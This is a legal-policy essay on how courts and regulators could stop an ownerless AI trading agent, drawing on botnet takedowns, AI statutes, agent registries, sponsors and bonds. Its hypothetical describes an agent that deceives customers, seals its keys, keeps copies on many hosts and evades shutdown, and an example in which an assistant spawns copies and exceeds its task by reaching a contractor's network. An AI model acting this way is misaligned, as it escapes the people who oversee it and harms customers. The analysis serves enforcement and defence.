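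Judge Denise Cote (2022), in *Google LLC v. Dmitry Starovikov, et al*, explained why taking command servers offline would not disable the Glupteba botnet. An ordinary botnet's software contains the address of its command server, so the network stops working when that server goes offline. Glupteba's software looked for server addresses in the transactions of particular Bitcoin accounts. If a host shut down a server, the operators could set up another and announce its address on the blockchain, where no company could remove it.

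In December 2021, the court let Google ask hosting and domain companies to make reasonable efforts to disrupt the Glupteba botnet. Google then took servers offline, and the operators set up new ones. The Hacker News' *Glupteba Botnet* (2022) reports that a larger campaign began in June 2022 and that the number of command servers hidden on Tor, a network that conceals locations, had grown tenfold since 2021. Google's *A ruling in our legal case against the Glupteba botnet* reports 78 percent fewer infected machines after a year, but acknowledges that the operators were active again outside Google's platforms. Some of the decline may be due to technical measures that Google took without the court's help. Another campaign followed around November 2023, according to Unit 42, a security research group.

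Google had less trouble with notice. It sent emails, texts and WhatsApp messages to contact details used to register the botnet's domains, and published the papers online. Cote held that this was enough notice for a default judgment against the unknown defendants. Google did not have to prove that each one had read the messages.

The two named defendants eventually appeared and offered to supply the private keys to Glupteba's Bitcoin accounts. They wanted $1 million each, $110,000 for their lawyer and a promise that Google would not report them to law enforcement. Google refused and reported the offer. The keys mattered because whoever had them could announce a new server to the whole botnet. An ownerless agent might use a similar channel with a sealed key that no person could sell or surrender.

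### The deletion of PlugX

PlugX gave hackers backed by the Chinese government access to Windows computers. According to Schneier on Security's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (2025), the FBI gained access to the hackers' command server and used it to find infected machines. The FBI then sent a command that made PlugX delete itself.

The FBI obtained nine warrants in Pennsylvania, beginning in August 2024. By the time the last one expired on January 3, 2025, it had removed the PlugX software from about 4,258 U.S. computers and networks, according to the Justice Department. Deletion did not protect those machines from a new infection, and this version could spread through USB drives.

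In the Coreflood and PlugX cases, officials stopped the software by using commands its creators had built into it. An agent that makes its own decisions may have no command server to take over. If someone can approve updates to its code, investigators could try to use that power to stop it. Otherwise they have to find the computers it runs on.

An agent on rented machines is easier to stop than these botnets in one respect, because a hosting company knows it has a customer and can end the service. Botnets run on the computers of thousands of people who don't know their machines are infected. An escaped agent on hacked computers would be harder to stop, since no hosting company could end its rental and no command server would control it.

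### Harm to bystanders and other people's computers

A shutdown can hurt people unconnected to the case. In 2014, Microsoft obtained control of 22 domains belonging to No-IP, a company whose service criminals were using. This interrupted service for many of No-IP's legitimate customers. Narrower orders reduce this risk. The BadBox order included a request that hosts move innocent customers' content to new domains and tell those customers what had happened. An order to stop the example agent can name a single rental account.

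Shutting down the agent during a fall in prices may also hurt its customers, because those with winning trades may be unable to close them. This is a reason to preserve the trading records, but letting the agent continue would expose more people to trades it might not honour.

Deleting software from a stranger's computer also raises a concern under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches and seizures. In the Coreflood case, the judge found that protecting the public was a "special need" that made individual warrants impractical. The government still asked for written consent before removing the software. By June it had sent about 19,000 uninstall commands on behalf of 24 organizations and other victims, none of whom reported problems.

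The FBI went further with PlugX by deleting it from infected computers without the owners' consent, and notified them through their internet providers. It had warrants and had tested that the commands did not affect the computers' legitimate functions. But Rule 41 authorizes officers to search, seize or copy information, and does not mention deletion. Treating deletion as seizure is easier to accept for a small piece of malware than for an AI agent whose files might contain evidence or the only copy of a key. If the agent runs on rented computers, officials can usually avoid the problem by asking the host to disconnect the machine and keep the files.

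### Copies abroad and pressure on validators

A US judge cannot simply order a foreign company with no US business to turn off a machine in its own country, so removing only the copies in the United States might achieve little. International cooperation in the botnet cases gives some reason for optimism. Estonian authorities seized older Coreflood servers at the US government's request, and The Record reports that French authorities and the security firm Sekoia.io helped with PlugX. But cooperation takes time, and an agent can rent another machine in minutes.

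Some enforcers might therefore prefer to ask validators to refuse the agent's transactions. This could stop the agent from moving its money, wherever its computers were. But Allen and colleagues explain that blockchains aim to remain usable even if an adversary controls some of the validators. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, and a different validator usually chooses the contents of each one. If 90 percent of validators refused the agent's transactions, the average wait would be ten blocks, or two minutes. If 99 percent refused, it would be 20 minutes.

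Validators could block the agent completely only if enough of them also rejected other validators' blocks containing its transactions. That could split the network, and the same method could be used to block a political dissident's donations. The harm would be out of proportion to a $3.0 million fraud. The few validators of a small blockchain could act more easily if they cooperated, as Sui's did after the Cetus theft.

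### Shutdown powers in AI laws

Recent AI laws mostly impose duties on companies that develop or supply AI, so they are poorly suited to an agent without an operator. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents, including some in which they lose control of a model, but it does not give officials the power to shut down someone else's copy of a model.

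Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and to fine a provider that refuses. These measures could stop an agent that depends on the provider's own service. If the agent runs an open-weight model, the provider can remove the official download but cannot delete the agent's copy.

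An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Even that requirement would have covered only models and modified versions under the developer's control, so it would not have applied to the example agent.

Congress could instead pass a statute requiring a hosting company to disconnect a particular machine, even without proof that the company was helping anyone break an injunction. The GENIUS Act similarly requires stablecoin issuers to freeze particular coins. The statute would need to give the company and its customers a prompt hearing, because an order based on a mistaken address could shut down an honest business.

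### Disconnecting the example agent

Suppose all the example agent's hosting payments go to one company in Virginia. The CFTC could sue the unknown launcher and ask a judge to freeze the assets before anyone warns the agent. The Commodity Exchange Act allows a court to do this without giving notice first. The CFTC could then serve the order on the host and seek a further injunction against the trading. Unlike the order in the Ooki case, the order to the host would have to cover the machine that runs the agent.

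The order should direct the host to disconnect the machine from the internet but leave its power on. The agent could then not trade or send a signed transfer to the blockchain, and the sealed key would remain in the machine's memory, whereas an immediate shutdown might destroy it. Before the machine is disconnected, investigators should read any published code to learn how the program reacts to losing its connection. They should also check whether a key-management service could supply the key to another machine, because a second copy of the agent could still move the money.

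Running costs limit how long the agent can keep copies active on many hosts. Twenty active copies at $500 a day each would cost $10,000 a day and use up the ether in 150 days if the agent earned nothing. Two hundred copies would use it up in 15 days. Inactive backups would be much cheaper, so the agent might keep only one copy running and replace it when a host removed it.

Investigators should find as many of an agent's hosts as they can and have them all disconnect it on the same day. Removing copies one by one gives the agent time to react. Waiting for it to run out of money harms its customers, who cannot recover what it spends on computers.

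## Requirements before launch, such as identity, sponsors and bonds

Freezes, forfeiture and shutdown orders begin after customers have lost money. By then, whoever launched the agent may have disappeared, and the agent may have exchanged its stablecoin for ether. A government could instead require someone to identify an AI agent, answer for it and set money aside before it deals with the public. Countries already have similar requirements for ships.

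### Registration and insurance of ships

A merchant ship that trades internationally normally has to be on a country's register, which names the ship's owner. The ship flies that country's flag, and the country must inspect it and has legal authority over it at sea. Large ships also have an identification number that stays the same when the name, owner or flag changes.

Oil tankers show how compulsory insurance can work. Under the 1992 Civil Liability Convention, the owner of a ship carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil as cargo must have insurance or another financial guarantee for pollution damage. Victims can claim directly against the insurer, so they don't have to find the owner first. Member countries must also make sure that foreign tankers entering their ports have cover. The United States has not joined the convention, but its Oil Pollution Act has similar rules, and officials can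 keep a ship without proof of cover out of port.

If similar rules had applied to the example agent, its customers would have had a named party to sue and a source of money that the agent could not spend. But officials can check a tanker's papers because it has to enter a port to unload. An AI agent has no equivalent checkpoint, so any rule for agents depends on finding a business that the agent can't avoid using.

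### Thin and thick identity

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib distinguish two kinds of identity the law might need. Thin identity connects an AI system's actions to a responsible human. Thick identity identifies the AI agent as a lasting unit with consistent goals, so that a penalty falls on the agent that did the harm.

They imagine a person who lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends cheaper open-source agents to test nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI finds that the home has been connecting through a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

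With thin identity, investigators would know whom to question, but that person may have done nothing wrong, or may be dead, abroad or unable to pay. Arbel and colleagues compare the problem to a murder committed by a shop employee. Punishing only the employer would do little to prevent such crimes, because the employer usually doesn't know what the employee is planning. Arbel and colleagues conclude that the law must also be able to penalize AI agents directly, which requires thick identity.

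Thick identity is difficult to establish because an agent can copy itself, change its model or work as part of a group. If there are 17 copies of an agent, it is unclear whether they are one agent or 17. Arbel and colleagues avoid this question by attaching legal rights and liabilities to a new kind of company.

### The algorithmic corporation

An algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, would belong to humans but have AI managers. It would work as follows:

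1. One or more people form the corporation and disclose that they own it. A later change of owner takes effect only when someone records it publicly.
2. A national register assigns the corporation a unique number and stores its public keys.
3. The owners give an AI manager a private key with "owner" permissions. The manager can use it to make contracts, spend the corporation's money and settle lawsuits.
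4. The manager gives other AI systems narrower permissions. One might be able to spend up to $100, while another can only read network settings.
5. A bank or supplier checks each signature and permission against the register, which takes a fraction of a second.

The corporation owns the money and other property that its AI systems use, and claimants can sue it in its own name. Anything signed with its credentials counts as its own act, so it can't argue that a subordinate AI exceeded its instructions. The human owners have limited liability, like the members of an LLC, but a court could make them pay more if they underfunded the corporation, used it for fraud, ordered the wrongdoing or were negligent in creating the AI.

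Despite the name of the key, the human owners don't run the corporation from day to day. Arbel and colleagues expect the AI manager to guard the key for its own reasons, and their argument has three premises:

- An AI agent needs resources to achieve almost any goal, and above all it needs computing power.
- It can hold those resources only through its corporation.
- It will act in ways that protect them.

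If all three are true, the manager will share control only with AI systems that have similar goals, and will avoid conduct that could lead a court to take the corporation's assets. Corporations with careless managers will run out of money and disappear. The argument applies even if AI systems don't feel fear or want anything in a human sense, as long as they behave in ways that tend to achieve their goals.

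The second premise is the weakest, because the example agent already holds $1.5 million in ether without a corporation. A penalty on a corporation won't deter an agent that could do just as well without one. The third premise is also doubtful when a corporation is nearly broke, since its manager has little to lose by taking a large risk.

Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that human owners might take the money out as dividends and close the corporation if its AI pursued goals they didn't share. Taking the money out is easy if a bank holds it. If the corporation holds ether and only the AI has the key, the owners could have as much trouble getting the money as a creditor would. A court could order the register to replace the manager's key. Banks would then accept only the new key, but Ethereum would still accept transfers signed with the old one.

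The A-corp proposal advises against building A-corps on a blockchain, because blockchains are designed to work anonymously and without government involvement. This advice may matter more to an enforcer than the corporate form. A statute could require an A-corp to keep its assets with custodians, or to give a court-approved custodian a backup key to any ether the A-corp holds. The existing DAO LLC statutes require neither.

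### What an agent identifier proves

A government could require identifiers for AI agents without creating a new kind of company. According to *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), an identifier should link an agent's operator, online address, software version, authority over a wallet, permitted tasks and past behaviour.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an identifier with four parts: a fingerprint of the AI model, a record of how the agent normally behaves, a cryptographic identity and a time-limited authorization from a responsible human. The behavioural record is meant to catch an operator who registers one model and secretly runs another. The human would also commit collateral before the agent acts.

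The model fingerprint would be of limited use against the example agent, because everyone running the same open-weight model has the same fingerprint. Ramil and colleagues also assume that attackers can register valid identities at almost no cost. The authorization and collateral are therefore the most useful parts for a victim, provided someone has checked that the human exists.

The best-known working system, ERC-8004, doesn't check this. It is a standard for registering AI agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, and it went live on January 29, 2026. *ERC-8004* describes three registries, for identity, reputation and validation. Anyone can create an identity, which is a transferable token that points to a file describing the agent. Whoever controls the blockchain address that holds the token owns it, so the example agent could register itself and own its entry.

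The *ERC-8004* specification acknowledges that it can't guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are "non-malicious". Its first draft (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) left users to check whether a registered web domain belonged to the agent. *ERC-8273*, a later Ethereum proposal, notes that nobody can reliably guarantee that the same agent stays behind an account. A ship's permanent number is more useful because an inspector can compare it with the ship.

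Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and a live service | 3 percent | 4 percent | 15 percent |
| Share of reviewers who appeared to be coordinated fakes | 73.5 percent | 59.2 percent | 90.6 percent |
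| Typical cost of faking or ruining a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Only about 12,000 of the 173,000 registered agents had both a valid file and a service that responded. The reputation registry doesn't let owners review their own agents, but an owner can easily create another address and review from there. After Xiong and colleagues removed suspected fake reviews on Base, 86.8 percent of the agents with reviews had no valid reviews left. The validation registry is meant to record independent checks of an agent's work, but they found no working version on any of the three blockchains.

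Ethereum's proposed *ERC-8126* would check an agent's code and wallet and give it a risk score from 0 to 100, although only the holder of the agent's wallet could see the detailed results. In the *ERC-8004* discussion thread, a developer suggests a standard way to report agents' failures, like the one ships have for collisions. This would help if customers could file the reports, since an agent that deceives people is unlikely to report itself.

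An ERC-8004 entry for the example agent could give an investigator a payment address and somewhere to send court papers, but it would not supply thin identity, because registration doesn't require anyone to name a human.

### A named human sponsor

A sponsor is a person or company that agrees in advance to answer for an agent. Knowing the sponsor's name would make it easier to give legal notice, but a useful rule would also require the sponsor to accept court papers, keep a way to stop the agent and move its assets, and report any loss of control. A launcher who sealed the only key could not stop the agent or move its assets, so the rule would prohibit the example agent's design even if its launcher were honest and easy to find.

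Because sponsors can die and companies can close, the register would need to list a successor for each sponsor, or a date on which the agent must stop if nobody renews its registration. The agent's own code can check the date, but hosts should check it too, because someone could remove the check from the code.

False names are harder to prevent. The invented heir in Hu and Fangting's design fiction shows why officials would have to confirm that a sponsor exists and understands the role. A real person with no money could also act as sponsor for a fee. Customers could sue that sponsor but would have little chance of collecting anything, so a sponsor rule also needs to require financial security.

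### How large a bond would have to be

A bond is money, or a financial company's promise to pay it, that becomes available if the person who provided the bond doesn't meet an obligation. To protect the example agent's customers, a custodian would have to hold the bond where the agent could not reach it. To compensate the customers fully, the bond would have to cover their $3.0 million loss minus whatever a court could collect from the agent's own holdings. The figures below exclude legal costs.

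| What the agent does before the freeze | Holdings a court can reach | Bond needed to pay everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1.50 million | $1.50 million |
| Converts 80 percent of its stablecoin to ether | $0.54 million | $2.46 million |
| Converts all its stablecoin to ether | $0.30 million | $2.70 million |
| Also empties its trading account | Nothing | $3.00 million |

A regulator has to set the size of a bond before anyone knows the loss. If every agent had to post a $500,000 bond, the example agent's customers could receive as little as 17 cents on the dollar. The bond could instead grow with the business, so that an agent with a $500,000 bond could not accept more than $500,000 of customers' money. Someone would have to enforce that limit, and the custodian that holds the bond could do so only if it also handled the customers' payments.

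Locking up $3.0 million for full cover would cost the sponsor $150,000 a year if the cash could earn 5 percent elsewhere. A surety company might guarantee the same amount for 2 percent, or $60,000 a year. It would expect the sponsor to repay any claims, so it would have its own reason to check the sponsor's identity and ability to stop the agent.

Insurance spreads the cost of losses over many agents. If one in 100 similar agents caused a $3 million loss each year, insuring each agent would cost $30,000 a year, plus a share of the insurer's expenses and profit. Insurers have little experience of such losses, so early prices could be much higher. *Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues, 2024) proposes mandatory insurance, a global register and four levels of risk. The proposal would class agents that manage money as high risk and require audits and continuous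 monitoring.

Insurers usually don't cover deliberate wrongdoing by the person they insure. Even the tanker convention lets an insurer refuse to pay if the owner caused the pollution on purpose. A bond can cover fraud, so it is better for customers of an agent designed to deceive them. Liability insurance also pays only if somebody is liable, so it would not help customers of the careful launcher whose weather-forecasting agent began to sell trades, unless the law made the launcher liable without fault.

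An insurance policy can also end while the agent keeps running. Under the tanker convention, required insurance generally can't end until three months after the authorities receive notice. A similar rule for agents would give a regulator time to have the host disconnect an agent whose sponsor had stopped paying the premiums.

Some developers have built bonds into software. A post in the *ERC-8004* discussion thread describes a system in which a customer deposits payment and a computer operator locks up collateral before doing a job. If someone disputes the result, the two sides narrow their disagreement to a single step of the calculation, which takes 11 rounds if there are 4 billion steps. Software then checks that step, and the loser forfeits their bond. This works when the dispute is about whether a computer ran a program correctly. The example agent could run its program perfectly and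 still mislead its customers, so a person would have to decide who gets its bond.

### Singapore's framework and know-your-agent checks

Singapore has gone further than most countries in writing guidance for AI agents. Its digital ministry announced a governance framework for them on January 22 at the World Economic Forum (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published version 1.5 in May after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it in June.

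IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) advises organizations to limit what agents can do, control their access to other systems and require human approval for important or irreversible actions. It also says humans must remain accountable. *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, explains that each agent should have a supervising human or department that authorizes its actions. This supervisor resembles a sponsor, but the framework is guidance for organizations that deploy agents and gives courts no new power over an agent that no organization admits to deploying.

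In October 2026, the government said that existing guidelines applied to AI agents and that it was reviewing its safeguards, as Tan (2026) reports in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*. On November 4, Tin Pei Ling, a member of parliament, proposed a national register where others could verify an agent's identity and authority. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reports that the minister Jasmin Lau supported the aim but said the government would first assess whether such a register was needed.

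Lau said people need to know who an agent is, what it may do and who is accountable for it. Businesses that check this are practising "know your agent", named after the "know your customer" rules that make banks identify their clients. The Monetary Authority of Singapore is working with banks and AI companies on a system to verify an agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through. IMDA is exploring whether the internet's domain name system could identify agents, and the government's technology agency is building an internal register of public agencies' agents and the officers responsible for them.

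According to AsiaOne, other countries exploring trusted identities for agents include the United States, China and Estonia. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose technical standards are mostly voluntary, asked for comments on how organizations should identify and authorize the agents they use. Like Singapore's framework, this work is most useful when an organization wants to manage its own agents. Selig's remarks about identifying the customer behind an agent's trades raise the same issue for the CFTC.

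### Agents that nobody registers

A person who wants an ownerless agent has an obvious reason not to register it, so a registration rule could burden honest developers and still miss the example agent.

Arbel and colleagues agree that voluntary registration would not be enough. Money launderers don't want to know who they are dealing with, and ordinary businesses may prefer not to ask because checking costs money. People injured by an agent may never have chosen to deal with it. Arbel and colleagues would therefore require businesses to verify agents' credentials, exclude unregistered agents from the financial system and possibly make businesses that fail to check share liability.

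They also expect companies that sell computing power to prefer registered agents, because a contract with an A-corp is enforceable. This is less convincing for a host that takes payment in advance. If the example agent pays for each day's computing up front, the host has little need to sue.

Trading services are the best place to require checks because they already identify their customers. Someone could open an account and secretly let an agent use it, but that person would be known and could be questioned. Hosts are less reliable, since some rent computers to anyone who pays in crypto. A stablecoin issuer can freeze an address but doesn't normally approve each transfer. To keep out unregistered agents, it would have to approve every address that receives its coins, including those of ordinary people.

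Decentralized exchanges and computing networks don't check their users, so an agent that uses only these could ignore the rule. Shipping has the same problem. Its rules make it harder to carry sanctioned oil but don't stop the trade, and some tankers use false flags and doubtful insurance and unload at ports where officials don't ask many questions.

Refusing to deal with unregistered agents could also make their money harder to recover. If no issuer or trading service would deal with the example agent, it would keep everything in ether, and a court might collect nothing. Customers as a group might still be better off if the checks protected enough of them. Many retail customers buy crypto from a trading service, which could refuse to send it to an unregistered agent's known address.

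If customers recover nothing with the checks in place, the checks must prevent enough of the original $3.0 million loss to outweigh what customers could have recovered without them. That recovery would be at most $1.5 million, so the checks leave customers better off if they prevent more than half of the loss. If the agent would have converted all its stablecoin before a freeze, customers would have recovered only $0.3 million, and the checks would leave them better off by preventing more than 10 percent of the loss.

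Some customers would get around the checks by moving crypto to their own wallets first. The agent could also use a new address for each customer, so that trading services would find it harder to recognize the agent. But a fraud that depends on the general public loses many victims when payment becomes complicated. The checks would do much less against an agent that steals crypto or sells to criminals, because it doesn't need payments from the public.

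### The cost to lawful users

Identity checks meant for agents also affect human customers. If trading services screened 1 million people and wrongly flagged 1 percent, 10,000 people would have to prove they were not unregistered software. A host that shared liability for a $3.0 million loss might also refuse a small developer who pays only $50 a month in rent.

Arbel and colleagues would limit the loss of privacy by letting a business verify an agent's credentials without learning its human owner's name. They compare this to a shop that accepts a credit card while the bank keeps the customer's details. Investigators could obtain the name through legal process. Someone would still have to keep a database linking people to their agents, and a leak could expose what those people buy and whom they pay.

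They also suggest a lighter version that would apply only to high-risk activities such as finance and healthcare. A bond rule could be narrower still, covering only agents that put the public's money at risk, such as those that take deposits or sell leveraged trades. The sponsor of such an agent should have to provide security before the agent accepts its first payment. An agent that buys groceries with its owner's money puts mainly that owner at risk, so the owner could decide how much protection to buy.

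A rule limited in this way would mostly reach people who intend to obey it. Some of them will still die, lose a key or fail to contain an agent. Their customers could then claim on a bond without finding a controller or extracting a sealed key.
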